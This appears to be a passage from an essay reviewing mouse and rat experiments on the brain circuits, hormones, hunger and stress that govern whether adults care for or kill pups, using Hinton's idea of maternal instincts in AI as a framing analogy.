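Hinton's explanation of why a human mother comes to her crying baby included both that she can't bear the sound and that she is rewarded for nurturing. The evidence from rodents supports something like each of these mechanisms and suggests that they work together.

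### How mutual inhibition makes a switch

Wild virgin female mice often kill pups, according to the research abstract in Neuroscience News' *Emotional Switchboard in Mouse Brain Reveals Infanticide Trigger*, but ordinary laboratory females are rather too gentle for studying infanticide. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (Miyamichi, 2024) explains that Long Mei, Dayu Lin and colleagues therefore used Rockland-Swiss mice, whose virgin females are more inclined to kill, in research published in 2023.

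The team traced the regions that connect to the MPOA and stimulated seven of them to see whether any caused an attack. The best candidate was the principal nucleus of the BNST. Blocking it with a chemical prevented infanticide almost every time, according to NYU Langone Health, where the researchers work. When they activated it with light, virgins and mothers attacked within a second and killed pups in nearly all trials, although they rarely attacked adults. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* reports that nursing females resumed caring for pups when the light went off.

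The neurons responsible in both the BNST and the MPOA carry the oestrogen receptor. In slices of living brain tissue, the team activated one group while recording from the other and found that each directly inhibits the other. In live mice, suppressing the MPOA's inhibition of the BNST led to infanticide, and strengthening it prevented infanticide. The same changes to the BNST's inhibition of the MPOA had the opposite effects.

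A simplified calculation shows why such an arrangement acts as a switch. Suppose that everything affecting an adult, including the pup's smell and the adult's own hormones, gives its care neurons a drive of 10 and its attack neurons a drive of 9. Each group fires at its own drive minus twice the other group's firing, and cannot go below zero:

care = 10 − 2 × attack

attack = 9 − 2 × care

When the adult finds the pup, both groups start to fire, the care neurons slightly faster. The care neurons therefore inhibit the attack neurons a little more than the attack neurons inhibit them. As the attack neurons slow down, they inhibit the care neurons less, so the care neurons fire faster and slow the attack neurons further. The gap widens until the care neurons are firing at 10 and the attack neurons have stopped.

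If we swap the drives, so that care gets 9 and attack gets 10, the same process ends with the attack neurons at 10 and the care neurons silent. Without the inhibition, the swap would have changed each group's firing by only one unit, but with it the animal kills a pup that it would have carried home before the swap. The inhibition helps the animal by keeping it from trying to groom and bite a pup at the same time, but it also means that a slight change in the drives can reverse what the animal does.

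The switch is harder to flip once it has settled. If the care neurons are already firing at 10 and the drives change to 9 for care and 10 for attack, the care neurons slow to 9, which is still enough to keep the attack neurons silent. The drive to attack would have to exceed 18 for those neurons to start firing. In this model, a small bias therefore matters most at the beginning of an encounter.

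The numbers are invented, and real neurons are much noisier, but the model fits several of the findings. Mei and colleagues found that in mothers, the care neurons in the MPOA become more excitable and the attack neurons in the BNST become less so, partly because of hormones. In the model, a mother's drives might then be 10 for care and 3 for attack. Light can force her attack neurons to fire, but once the light is off, they are too weak to keep inhibiting the care neurons, and she returns to caring.

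The model may also explain why killing galanin neurons had different effects in different animals. Some virgin females attacked pups, but mothers and fathers that lost many of these neurons only neglected them. If parents' attack neurons have little drive of their own, removing the care neurons leaves neither set of neurons active enough to produce much behaviour. Wu and colleagues similarly concluded that something other than the galanin neurons keeps attack switched off after mating.

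The mothers in Mei's experiments generally spared pups, whether or not the pups were their own. Relying on a proxy cue produces this kind of error. Having recently given birth usually meant that the nearest pup was the mother's, and the change in her brain doesn't depend on checking. The mothers still had the capacity to kill, and the researchers could trigger it in a second. Fathers also keep this capacity. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that they become more infanticidal when researchers activate neurons running to the MPOA from a region next to the amygdala.

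A two-way switch between care and attack is still an incomplete model. *Distinct preoptic-BST nuclei dissociate paternal and infanticidal behavior in mice* (Tsuneoka, Tokita and colleagues, 2015) linked infanticide by virgin males to a different part of the BNST. Neurons containing urocortin-3 promote neglect as well as attack, whereas the model produces neglect only when both drives are weak. Cells outside the switch can presumably also shift the balance between care and attack. *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues) found that one set of neurons using the signalling chemical serotonin runs to the MPOA and promotes care in mothers, while another set runs to the BNST and keeps virgin females from interacting with pups.

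### A wider network, and helping adults

Jamieson and Kohl conclude that care comes from a network spread across many brain regions, not from a single parenting centre. Internal state and experience keep altering how this network works. They describe it as robust, because an adult can care for infants with little or no practice, and flexible, because whether the adult does so depends on its condition and surroundings. They also think it is still unclear which neurons belong to a "parental circuit", since many of them take part in mating, fighting or other social behaviour.

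Some neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) that are active during contact with pups also seem to help with comforting adults. In a University of California, Los Angeles study published in March 2026, Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues found that the mice most attentive to pups also tended to comfort stressed adults the most. When the researchers silenced MPOA neurons that had been active when the mice were with pups, the mice helped stressed adults less, according to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*. A pathway from the MPOA to the dopamine system could increase or decrease both pup care and comforting.

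This is evidence for the old idea that helping among adults evolved from the care of infants. It also makes Hinton's proposal a little less strange, because it suggests that the brain circuits for parental care can support care for others besides helpless young. UCLA Health goes further and calls the MPOA a general hub for care directed at others. Jamieson and Kohl report only a partial overlap between the two sets of neurons. That seems a safer reading, because Kohl and colleagues had found little activity in the galanin neurons when mice met other adults, though those adults were intruders rather than distressed companions.

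### Mice, strains and motives

Nearly all the detailed circuit evidence comes from laboratory mice, with older work in rats and some in sheep and voles. The strain of mouse matters a good deal. In Wu's study, virgin females from the line used for the ablation experiments were less maternal than those from the line used for the vomeronasal experiments, and Mei's group needed yet another strain to get females that killed pups. The same broad arrangement may exist in other species. *A fine line between attack and care* (Rigney, 2024) describes a pathway that affects both behaviors in virgin mandarin voles. Humans also have an MPOA and a BNST, but Lin cautioned that nobody knows whether they do the same jobs in people.

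The tests are also short and rather artificial. They often last half an hour or less, take place in a cage with food and no predators, and frequently use pups that aren't the adult's own. Stimulating neurons with light makes them fire in a pattern they might never produce on their own. These limits don't make the results wrong, but if a male grooms a pup for five minutes during laser stimulation, that doesn't show he would raise it.

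A deeper difficulty is that researchers have to infer motive from behaviour. In both the barrier test and the lever test, the reward is the pup's company, so neither test can distinguish wanting a pup nearby from wanting it to be well. An experimenter could separate the two motives by giving a rat one lever that brings her a cold pup and another that sends the pup to a warm nest where she can't follow.

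## Laboratory experiments on hormones, mating and experience

An experimenter can use a flash of light to stop a male mouse from attacking a pup for a few seconds. Pregnancy, mating and long contact with infants cause similar changes that last for weeks or months. These changes are clearer in wild house mice and virgin rats, which usually avoid or ignore pups, than in laboratory mice, because most virgin female laboratory mice already care for pups.

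### The hormones of pregnancy, in order

A mouse is pregnant for about 19 days. Prolactin, a hormone best known for its role in making milk, rises first, and the placenta then produces related hormones that act on the same receptors, the proteins a hormone must attach to for a cell to respond to it. Later in pregnancy, progesterone and oestradiol, the main form of oestrogen, rise steeply. Both fall sharply at birth, when the mother expels the placenta. She also releases oxytocin, which makes the womb contract and acts in the brain. Prolactin stays high afterwards to support milk production.

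To find out which of these changes matter, researchers removed rats' ovaries and controlled which hormones the rats received. Jamieson and Kohl report that oestradiol made the rats start caring for pups sooner, while progesterone alone did not. But giving the rats progesterone for four to ten days first strengthened their response to oestradiol and reduced the dose needed. In mice, oestradiol brought on maternal behaviour within hours of the end of progesterone treatment, but continuing the oestradiol for too long made the mice worse at retrieving pups and building nests.

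Progesterone can also inhibit the onset of maternal behaviour when it is given to rats late in pregnancy, just before its level would normally fall, as Feller, McGinity and Cafferty (2025) note in *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain*. So two females with the same current hormone levels could respond differently to a pup because one has had high progesterone for a fortnight and the other hasn't. One proposed explanation is that long exposure to progesterone changes how neurons in the MPOA package their DNA, so that oestradiol can later switch on more genes.

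This dependence on timing makes some sense if hormones serve as a proxy cue for birth. Hormone levels rise and fall in every reproductive cycle, so a high level on one day is weak evidence that pups are coming. A long rise in progesterone followed by a sudden fall is a much better sign that a female is about to give birth.

### What the ovarian hormones do to galanin neurons

Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023), in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, studied how these hormones act on the galanin neurons of the MPOA, which mice need for parenting. They first tested females with pups before, during and after pregnancy. Virgins took nearly eight minutes on average to retrieve a pup, but by day 18 of pregnancy they took 40 seconds. Practice did not explain the improvement. Females without ovaries met pups just as often but did not improve in the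 same way, and pregnant females that first met pups on day 18 did well immediately.

The researchers then used a virus to delete the receptor for either oestradiol or progesterone, at first throughout the MPOA and later only in its galanin neurons. Both times, virgins behaved as before, but pregnancy no longer improved retrieving or crouching, or increased time in the nest. Losing either receptor was enough to cause this, so neither hormone can substitute for the other. The mice still reached the pups as quickly as usual, which suggests that the deletion had not made them sluggish. Their care was still poor after they gave birth, so the hormones of birth and the presence of a litter did not make up for the lost effect of pregnancy. The groups were small (5 to 13 mice in the galanin experiments), but the effects were large.

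Recordings from brain slices showed that the two hormones change the neurons differently. Oestradiol makes galanin neurons quieter at rest but easier to excite when a signal arrives. Progesterone gives them more dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where a neuron receives signals, and more excitatory inputs. Deleting the oestrogen receptor prevented the changes in resting activity and excitability but not the new inputs. Deleting the progesterone receptor prevented the new inputs but not the changes in resting activity and excitability.

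A neuron that is quiet at rest and responds strongly to a pup gives a clearer signal. As an invented example, suppose a virgin's neuron fires five times a second at rest and ten times when she sniffs a pup. If pregnancy changes those rates to one and twelve, the pup increases the neuron's firing twelvefold instead of doubling it. Ammari and colleagues saw something similar in live mice. In late pregnancy, fewer galanin neurons were active overall, and their responses to pups were stronger and easier to distinguish from their responses to other things.

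The neurons lost their extra excitability straight after birth, and their resting activity returned to the level seen in virgins within about a month. The additional inputs, the selective responses to pups and most of the improvement in care remained, even though hormone levels had returned to normal by then. The new inputs plausibly explain why the improvement lasted, but the team didn't test this by removing them.

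In these mice, the ovarian hormones had much of their effect before there was a baby to nurture. They altered the circuit, which then kept working without them. Hinton, by contrast, spoke of hormones rewarding a mother for nurturing.

### Prolactin and oxytocin

Prolactin acts on the same region. When researchers delete its receptor from the MPOA of female mice, the mice still produce milk but do not look after their pups. In *A reduction in voluntary physical activity in early pregnancy in mice*, these mothers abandoned their litters after birth, and far fewer of their pups were alive on the third day. Being physically able to feed pups is evidently not enough to make a mouse do it.

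Prolactin can also start care. *The Prolactin Family of Hormones as Regulators of Maternal Mood and Behavior* reports that infusing it into the MPOA made non-pregnant rats maternal, and at a lower dose than was needed when it was infused into the brain's fluid-filled cavities. Some cells that respond to prolactin affect only part of care. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, researchers removed the prolactin receptor from another group of cells in the preoptic area. The mothers became slower to retrieve pups, but they built nests, groomed and crouched as usual.

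The result for oxytocin was almost the reverse. Feller and colleagues describe mice lacking the oxytocin receptor in the MPOA that produced less milk but retrieved pups and crouched over them normally. The reviewers caution that the experimenters measured only a few aspects of care, and a mother might retrieve well in a test and still be inattentive for the rest of the day.

Oxytocin seems to matter most for starting care. Supplying it to the brains of rats and sheep promotes maternal behaviour, and blocking it delays the onset. Mice born without oxytocin or its receptor take longer to begin looking after pups, but Jamieson and Kohl call their deficits after that point "surprisingly subtle". Evidence from Caesarean births is consistent with this. Older studies found that rats still showed a good deal of maternal behaviour after a Caesarean, so most of the preparation must happen during pregnancy.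 More recent work found that these mothers were slower to retrieve pups and groomed them less, and that extra oxytocin partly corrected this.

Male mice depend on oxytocin much more than females do. In an experiment Miyamichi describes, researchers deleted the oxytocin gene in the males' paraventricular nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that makes much of the brain's oxytocin. The males then retrieved far fewer pups and spent less time caring for them. Males and females can therefore behave much the same way towards a pup while relying on different hormones.

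### The male's timer

A male mouse's behaviour towards pups changes on nearly the same schedule as his mate's, even though he doesn't go through pregnancy. *Genetic Mediation of Infanticide and Parental Behavior* (Perrigo, Belvin and colleagues, 1993) summarises the pattern in a laboratory stock called CF-1. About half of virgin males kill a pup placed in their cage. Immediately after mating, the figure rises to 90%. Three weeks later, around when their own pups would be born, almost no males kill, and most carry pups to the nest and keep them warm. Between 50 and 60 days after mating, many start killing again.

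The researchers say this return coincides with weaning, which is roughly right. In that laboratory, pups were born on day 19 and weaned at 23 days old, so they left their mother on about day 42. The male's tolerance therefore outlasts their dependence by a week or two.

Perrigo's team also tested 20 males descended from wild mice trapped in Canada. Virgin males of this stock are more violent, and 80–90% of them kill pups. Yet after mating, they stopped killing pups and later resumed on the same timetable as the CF-1 males. The team concluded that selection may act separately on the tendency to kill and on the mechanism that suspends it.

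That mechanism does not depend on contact with a female after mating, because CF-1 males go through the whole sequence without it. Perrigo, Belvin and vom Saal (1991) found in *Individual variation in the neural timing of infanticide and parental behavior* that living with a female without mating does not stop these males from killing. The timing also does not seem to come from the testes or the pituitary, the gland below the brain that controls many other hormones. In *Fetal, hormonal and experiential factors influencing the mating-induced regulation of infanticide* (1989), males that had lost either of these still stopped killing on schedule, although virgin males did appear to need testosterone to kill at all.

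That leaves mating itself, or more exactly ejaculation, which appears to start a timer in the male's brain. In *Time and Sex in the Male Mouse*, Perrigo, Belvin and vom Saal (1992) kept some males on an artificial 22-hour day, with 11 hours of light and 11 of darkness, and others on a 27-hour day. The timing of the change in behavior depended on the number of light and dark cycles since mating rather than the number of hours. For a male that needed 19 cycles, the change would come after 17.4 ordinary days in the first group and 21.4 in the second.

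Males kept in constant darkness also stopped killing, though later than usual, so they can't have been relying on the lights alone. Constant light made them stop sooner. The males probably time the change with an internal daily clock that light can adjust. The timing isn't very precise. Most males alternated between killing and caring for several days before they settled, and in males over 18 months old the change came much later. In 1992 the researchers could not name any simple physiological mechanism that would explain the timing.

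Mating is an indirect cue to paternity. A pup that a male meets could have come from a mating three weeks earlier, but not from one three days earlier. Elwood and Stolzenberg (2020), in *Flipping the parental switch*, conclude that the change is in the male's own state, and that he does not recognise the young, their mother or the place where he mated. His relatedness to the pup makes no discernible difference in these tests. According to the Society for Neuroscience (2013), males that have mated and lived with a pregnant female gather and groom other males' pups as well.

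The rule fails when the date of mating is a poor guide to whether the pups a male meets are his own. A male whose mate has lost her litter will spare a rival's pups for weeks. Under the 27-hour days, a male that needed 19 cycles would still be dangerous when his own pups were born if the female's pregnancy still lasted 19 ordinary days. The male's behavior also doesn't depend on the pup's condition. A newborn is equally helpless whether he meets it 3, 25 or 60 days after mating, but it is likely to be safe with him only on day 25.

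Other cues partly make up for these weaknesses. CF-1 males also stop killing when pups are born in their home cage. Elwood and Stolzenberg write that in many species, the change requires the male to mate and then live with the pregnant female. Catherine Dulac, who led the research on galanin neurons, told the Harvard Gazette in *Parental controls* (2014) that when males are separated from females right after mating, half become paternal three weeks later. That is well short of the "virtually all" in Perrigo's stock, so mating alone may be enough in some strains but not in others.

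The role of prolactin, which comes mainly from the pituitary, is also unresolved. Males without a pituitary stopped killing pups at the usual time, but *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* reports that deleting the prolactin receptor in the MPOA disrupted paternal care in sexually experienced male mice. Both findings could be true if males need prolactin to care for pups but not to stop killing them.

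### Learning to care from pups and from mothers

Adults can also become caregivers without mating or pregnancy, through repeated contact with infants, a process called sensitisation. Virgin female rats usually avoid pups at first, tolerate them after two or three days, and care for them after five to seven days, according to Martín-Sánchez, Valera-Marín and colleagues (2015) in *Wired for motherhood*. Researchers generally leave pups with the rat around the clock and replace them daily, since a virgin has no milk. Male rats can take about a week, while some juvenile females need only a day, according to *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*.

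Sensitisation still works in female rats after removal of the ovaries or pituitary, so the hormones of pregnancy can't be the only way to activate the circuits for care. But those hormones make a mother respond sooner, and a newborn rat could not survive a week without care while its mother got used to it.

Jamieson and Kohl report that repeated contact with pups increases activity in the MPOA and in oxytocin neurons, and engages the dopamine system. It also weakens the BNST-to-lateral habenula pathway that responds to pups' distress calls. The pups therefore seem to become more attractive and less unpleasant. In this case learning creates care, though later learning can also gradually erode it.

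Virgin mice learn to care for pups faster than virgin rats do. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues gave one group of virgin mice two hours a day with pups and housed another group, which they called godmothers, with a mother and her litter from the litter's birth. The virgins with daily visits gave full care after two sessions. The godmothers gave full care from the first test and crouched over the pups more than the mothers did.

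However, neither group defended the pups. A strange male that enters the cage may kill the litter, and nursing mothers attack him. The godmothers did not, even when the pups were with them. They would have scored as well as mothers or better on a test of retrieving and crouching, but they lacked the riskiest part of maternal behaviour.

Living with a mother and her litter doesn't always make virgin rats maternal. In *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, virgins that had lived with a litter since its birth still showed no maternal behaviour eight or nine days later. Perhaps they had too little direct contact with the pups while the mother was looking after them.

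In mice, mothers seem to play a more active part. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, filmed virgin females living with a mother and her litter for several days. When a virgin left the nest, the mother often chased her back. This happened hundreds of times, and virgins that the mother herded more on the first day were more likely to be retrieving pups by the end of that day. The virgins also began to retrieve sooner than virgins that lived with pups but no mother. However, the researchers used a lenient threshold, counting a virgin as reliable once she retrieved in more than one trial out of ten.

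The team then tested whether watching was enough. Over four days, each virgin was present while a mother retrieved pups 40 times. About half an hour after each day's demonstrations, they tested the virgin herself.

| What the virgin experienced | Virgins that began retrieving |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations with no barrier | 11 of 15 |
| Demonstrations behind a clear barrier | 12 of 19 |
| Demonstrations behind an opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
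| Clear barrier, but no oxytocin receptors | 3 of 10 |

The clear barrier, which prevented contact, made almost no difference, but the opaque one, which blocked the view, nearly abolished the effect. The effect seems to involve oxytocin in the hearing part of the brain. When the researchers blocked oxytocin in the left auditory cortex before the demonstrations, only 2 of 10 virgins learned to retrieve pups, compared with 7 of 9 that received salt water. Carcea and colleagues think that watching a mother releases oxytocin just as the pups are calling, making the virgin's brain more responsive to the calls.

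The virgins may already have been able to retrieve pups, rather than learning to do so by copying the mothers. Jamieson and Kohl cite a recent preprint in which virgins became more parental after watching videos of adult mice that weren't caring for pups. If that result holds up, the sight of other mice may simply arouse the virgin and activate the behaviour.

### What established care no longer needs

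Once care has begun, it can continue without some of the conditions that started it. Feller and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed the ovaries of rats that had recently given birth. Mothers that had the operation within 24 hours of birth licked and groomed their pups much less, while those that had it after 48 to 72 hours remained maternal. Something in the first two or three days, very likely contact with the pups, had made the ovaries unnecessary for care.

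Progesterone also stops interfering with parental care. It rises again while rats are nursing and peaks around the tenth day, but the mothers don't abandon their young. Progesterone implants made male mice that weren't fathers more likely to attack pups, but had no measurable effect on how fathers behaved. One possible reason is that parents have fewer progesterone receptors in the MPOA, so the same amount has less effect there.

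| What helps to start care | What happens once care is established |
|---|---|
| Ovarian hormones in pregnancy | Rats remain maternal if they lose their ovaries two or three days after birth |
| Oxytocin, in females | Silencing oxytocin neurons delays retrieval in virgin mice, but has little effect once they have begun |
| Mating, in male mice | Many males start killing again after 50–60 days |
| Repeated contact with pups | The change can last for weeks to months |

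Prolactin is not in the table because the experiments don't show whether mothers need it to start caring for pups, to continue or both. In the mice that abandoned their litters, researchers had deleted the prolactin receptor before the females mated, so the experiment couldn't separate these possibilities. Deleting the receptor in mothers already caring for pups would test whether they need prolactin to continue.

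Once care is established, it depends less on its original trigger but still depends on the underlying circuits. Losing galanin neurons or dopamine impairs care even in mothers. Experience may also protect care against later disturbances, including hunger.

The male's timer is the difficult case, because his care can end without anything happening to him or the pups. However, the males in the timing experiments lived without a litter and met a pup for no more than half an hour in each test. A father that stays in the nest for three weeks has far more contact with pups than most virgin rats need to become caregivers, and this contact might keep him caring after the timer has run out. To test this, researchers could leave some males with their litters until weaning, keep others alone, and give each male a newborn pup on day 60.

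## Laboratory experiments on hunger and stress

Virgin female laboratory mice rarely harm pups, but Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* that about 60% attacked them after a few hours without food. Experiments on hunger test whether care persists when the carer's internal state changes. Stress can also lead to neglect and infanticide, though apparently through a different mechanism. Most of the dramatic reversals in these experiments occur in virgins with no experience of pups, and care is much harder to disrupt in mothers.

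### A few hours without food

The female mice in Cao's experiments had never met a pup. Each lived alone for four days before the researchers put two pups in her cage and filmed her for 15 minutes. They then took away her food and tested her again about six hours later. The fast fell in the dark hours, when mice do most of their eating, so it was probably harder on them than skipping lunch is on a person.

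The share of females that attacked pups rose with the length of the fast up to about three hours, then levelled off. It fell again after an hour or two with food. Hunger led to attacks in the second test both by females that had cared for pups in the first and by females that had ignored them.

Hunger did not make the mice more likely to attack adult mice of either sex, or crickets. They also don't seem to have mistaken the pups for food. Certain hunger neurons normally become less active as soon as a hungry mouse detects something to eat, but their activity rose when these mice investigated pups. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a reviewer thought it would be more informative to know whether the mice ate the pups, but legal and ethical limits prevented the researchers from finding out.

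For the same reasons, the researchers removed the pups at the first attack, so the 60% refers to attacks rather than deaths. It also includes some females that handled pups roughly while carrying them around the cage, which the same reviewer suggested might be a sign of anxiety.

Stress doesn't explain why these females attacked. Going without food is unpleasant, so the team gave the mice two standard anxiety tests. An anxious mouse tends to stay in the walled arms of a raised maze and near the edges of an open box, but the hungry mice behaved much as they had when fed. Other stressors also didn't affect the mice the way hunger did. A longer fast, though, might well add stress to hunger.

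### From hunger to the MPOA

The hunger neurons are in the arcuate nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus. They are called AgRP neurons, after one of the signalling molecules they release, and they drive a mouse to eat. When Cao and colleagues activated them in well-fed virgin mice, the mice attacked pups. Suppressing the same neurons in hungry virgins made attacks much rarer.

AgRP neurons have branches to more than a dozen parts of the brain, and the researchers used light to stimulate three of these branches separately. Stimulating the branch to the MPOA for 30 minutes before the mice met pups made all the well-fed mice attack. Fifteen minutes of stimulation had no effect, and neither did stimulation during the encounter. Stimulating the branch to the paraventricular nucleus made mice eat more but didn't change how they treated pups. Stimulating a branch to an area next to the MPOA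 affected neither behavior. Each group had only five or six mice, so the results are better evidence that stimulating the MPOA branch can cause attacks than of how often it would do so in a larger population.

The half-hour delay is probably due to neuropeptide Y (NPY), a molecule that AgRP neurons release and that seems to build up and spread through the tissue rather than pass quickly from cell to cell. Reducing NPY in the branch to the MPOA delayed the attacks of hungry mice but did not prevent them, perhaps because some NPY remained. The reduction didn't change how much the mice ate, so hunger's effects on eating and on care are at least partly separate.

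### How two internal states combine

About 40% of the hungry females did not attack. They were as hungry as the attackers, since they ate about as much when food came back and had similar blood levels of ghrelin, a hormone linked to hunger. The oestrous cycle, the reproductive cycle that female mice go through every four or five days, explained part of the difference. Among hungry females, 70% of the 40 in metoestrus (the stage just after the fertile one) attacked, compared with 32% of the 19 in oestrus (the fertile stage).

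The hormones progesterone and oestradiol rise and fall over the oestrous cycle. Neither hormone's level alone predicted attacks, but more females attacked when the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol was higher. Pregnant mice provided a check because they have far more of both hormones than virgins do, but in a similar ratio. When hungry, they attacked at about the rate the ratio predicted. The ratio is poor at predicting whether an individual mouse will attack, though. In the researchers' statistical model, it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in which virgins attacked.

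The team then deleted the receptors for these hormones from the MPOA. They calculated the expected attack rate for each group by averaging the rates for the stages of the cycle its mice were in. According to the *Peer Review File*, the group without oestrogen receptors had 11 mice, including four in oestrus and two in metestrus, which gave an expected rate of 40%. With so few mice, chance could plausibly have produced a rate from 17% to 78%, but all 11 attacked. Without the receptor, MPOA neurons respond as if there were very little oestradiol, which resembles a very high ratio of progesterone to oestradiol. Deleting the progesterone receptor had the opposite effect, and 23% attacked instead of the expected 53%.

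Deleting either receptor from the arcuate nucleus made no difference, so the hormones have this effect in the MPOA. None of the mice attacked pups before going hungry, whichever receptor they had lost.

Cao and colleagues traced the combined effect to HCN channels, which are pores in a neuron's membrane. The electrical current through them helps keep the neuron ready to fire. The stage of the cycle affects how many of these channels the neuron has, and the NPY released during hunger stops some of them from working.

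Suppose that an MPOA neuron needs at least 40 working channels to respond to a pup. It has 100 in oestrus and 60 in metestrus, and hunger disables half of them. (These numbers are invented.)

| Stage of the cycle | Working channels when fed | Working channels when hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Oestrus | 100: the neuron responds | 50: the neuron responds |
| Metestrus | 60: the neuron responds | 30: the neuron falls silent |

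Metestrus and hunger together silence an MPOA neuron, but neither does so alone. Once enough of these neurons are silent, they presumably stop inhibiting the neurons that promote attack, as in the two-way switch between care and attack that Mei and Lin's group described.

If the model is right, blocking the channels should make even a well-fed mouse attack. Four fed females became aggressive when the team put a blocking drug into their MPOA, but five others given the same fluid without the drug did not. The drugged mice didn't eat more than usual, and they attacked after an average of 80 seconds, compared with 219 seconds for hungry mice.

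This matters for testing any carer. An experimenter who studied only fed mice, at every stage of the cycle, would see hardly any attacks and might conclude that the cycle didn't affect pups' safety. Another who studied hungry mice only in oestrus would conclude that hunger was a fairly minor risk. Both would miss the most dangerous combination, hunger at another stage of the cycle, which can arise from an ordinary missed meal.

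A reviewer asked the researchers to set the hormone ratio directly, by removing the mice's ovaries and giving them measured amounts of each hormone. They tried this with pellets and with injections, and 51 of the 52 mice attacked when hungry, including all 14 that had received no hormone. Taken at face value, this contradicts the ratio account, because mice given only oestradiol should have been the least likely to attack. The researchers suspect that stress or inflammation from the procedures added to the effect of hunger. This is plausible, and would mean that hunger and stress together make attacks more likely than hunger alone does, but they did not test it.

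Recordings from six females with miniature microscopes on their heads fitted the model better. The two in oestrus spared the pups when hungry, and the other four attacked. During an attack, some MPOA neurons became more active and others less, rather than the whole area shutting down, and this altered pattern lasted after the attack. With each further attack, the neurons' resting activity fell, and the size of the fall predicted how soon the next attack would come. An attack therefore seems to make another one more likely.

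### Hungry mothers

Hunger alone does not determine how a mouse treats pups. If it did, nursing mothers would be the most dangerous carers, because they are the hungriest. *A Hypothalamic Circuit that Modulates Feeding and Parenting Behaviors* (Alcantara, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that females ate about 11 kilocalories a day before mating and 42 while nursing. Nursing mothers' AgRP neurons were more active than those of virgins even when the mothers had plenty of food.

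The researchers gave females a choice between food and pups. A machine at one end of a three-chamber arena dispensed food pellets, and the other end held scattered pups, nesting material and a shelter. The females were either nursing mothers or virgins that already cared for pups. When well fed, both groups carried all the pups to the shelter before eating.

After a fast, most of the virgins ate first, and they retrieved fewer pups. Most of the mothers still began with the pups and eventually retrieved every one, but they took longer because they kept stopping to eat. Hungry mothers also ate less with pups nearby than they did alone, while hungry virgins ate about the same amount either way. Hunger did not noticeably worsen the nests either group built for the pups.

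Reduced hunger evidently isn't why mothers put pups before food. Researchers labelled the MPOA neurons that were active while mothers looked after pups, and later silenced those neurons. Hungry mothers then went to the food and neglected the pups. Stimulating the AgRP branch to the MPOA likewise shifted both virgins and mothers from pups towards food. The same pathway can make inexperienced virgins attack pups, but in mothers it led to neglect.

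For about an hour, a hungry mother mouse comes fairly close to giving her pups the priority that Hinton wants AI to give people. She puts them first but doesn't ignore her own hunger altogether. Interrupting their care to eat probably does little harm in a warm arena with food a few steps away. In a field, a meal could take her much further from the nest, and a pup might die because of the delay.

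### Experience and hunger

Alcantara's virgins went without food for longer than Cao's, yet Alcantara's study reported no attacks on pups. When a reviewer of Cao's paper asked why, the reply in the *Peer Review File* cited the animals' different experience with pups. Alcantara and colleagues had sensitised their virgins by giving them two or three days with pups before the experiment, whereas Cao's virgins had met no pups before their first test.

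Experience seems to change a hungry virgin's response to pups from attack to neglect. An experienced virgin that hasn't been fed eats before she fetches the pups, but she doesn't kill them. Jamieson and Kohl treat this protection as established, although the evidence is a comparison between two laboratories that used different cages, fasts and tests. One laboratory also offered the hungry mice food, which may have given them less reason to attack. Experience is still a good explanation because it protects against other pressures as well, but neither team fasted experienced and inexperienced virgins side by side.

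According to Cao and colleagues, it is also unknown how a few days with pups would block the effect of hunger. Sensitisation might reduce the amount of NPY that reaches the MPOA, or make the neurons there better able to withstand it.

### Urocortin-3 neurons and the stress system

Stress may affect the circuits for care through its own route. Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, looked for neurons that become active when mice attack infants and found them in the perifornical area, a small part of the hypothalamus. Many of these neurons contain urocortin-3, a signalling molecule related to the brain's stress hormones.

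The urocortin-3 neurons were active after virgin males attacked pups. They were not active after the males fought each other, mothers defended a nest, or mice hunted or ate. The neurons seem to be involved specifically in behavior toward infants, which makes them a clear example of an anti-parental circuit.

Autry and colleagues used light to silence these neurons in eight virgin males that attacked pups. Fewer males attacked, and those that did took longer to start. The effect outlasted the light and was stronger when the males were tested again within the next day. They still fought adult intruders as usual, so silencing the neurons had not made them generally docile. But the males did not begin to look after the pups, and newborn pups die without food and warmth even if nothing attacks them.

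The researchers also activated the neurons in virgin females. Over three sessions, control females retrieved more pups and got faster, as virgins usually do with practice. The stimulated females got worse, mainly by neglecting the pups. By the third session they were retrieving fewer pups, more slowly, and spending less time with them in the nest. They did not attack significantly more often, although 3 of 15 rattled their tails at the pups, a sign of aggression that no control female showed.

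Different branches of these neurons seem to contribute different parts of the response. Jamieson and Kohl report that stimulating one branch made mice investigate pups less, stimulating a second made them shrink from pups, and stimulating a third led to attacks. The same group of neurons can therefore produce neglect or attack, depending on which of their targets they affect.

The evidence that stress works through these urocortin-3 neurons is less direct. They receive connections from neurons that release corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH), the molecule that starts the body's hormonal response to stress. But when Autry and colleagues exposed mice to a stressful experience, other cells in the perifornical area became active and the urocortin-3 neurons did not. Stress could still influence the urocortin-3 neurons through these connections, but perhaps only when a pup is also present.

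This route also differs from the one for hunger. Activating either AgRP or urocortin-3 neurons can reduce care, but activating AgRP neurons makes a mouse eat more, while activating urocortin-3 neurons made females eat slightly less. Treating hunger as just another kind of stress would therefore be a mistake.

### What CRH does

Researchers have also tested CRH itself. In one experiment that Jamieson and Kohl describe, experimenters gave virgin female rats without ovaries hormones that prepared them to care for pups, then put CRH into the fluid-filled cavities of their brains. The rats retrieved and groomed pups less, and at higher doses some killed them.

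The effects also depend on where CRH acts. In the MPOA of nursing rats, it impaired pup retrieval and especially nursing. In the front upper part of the BNST, it led mothers to neglect their pups. These are serious failures, but Jamieson and Kohl report killing only by the virgins.

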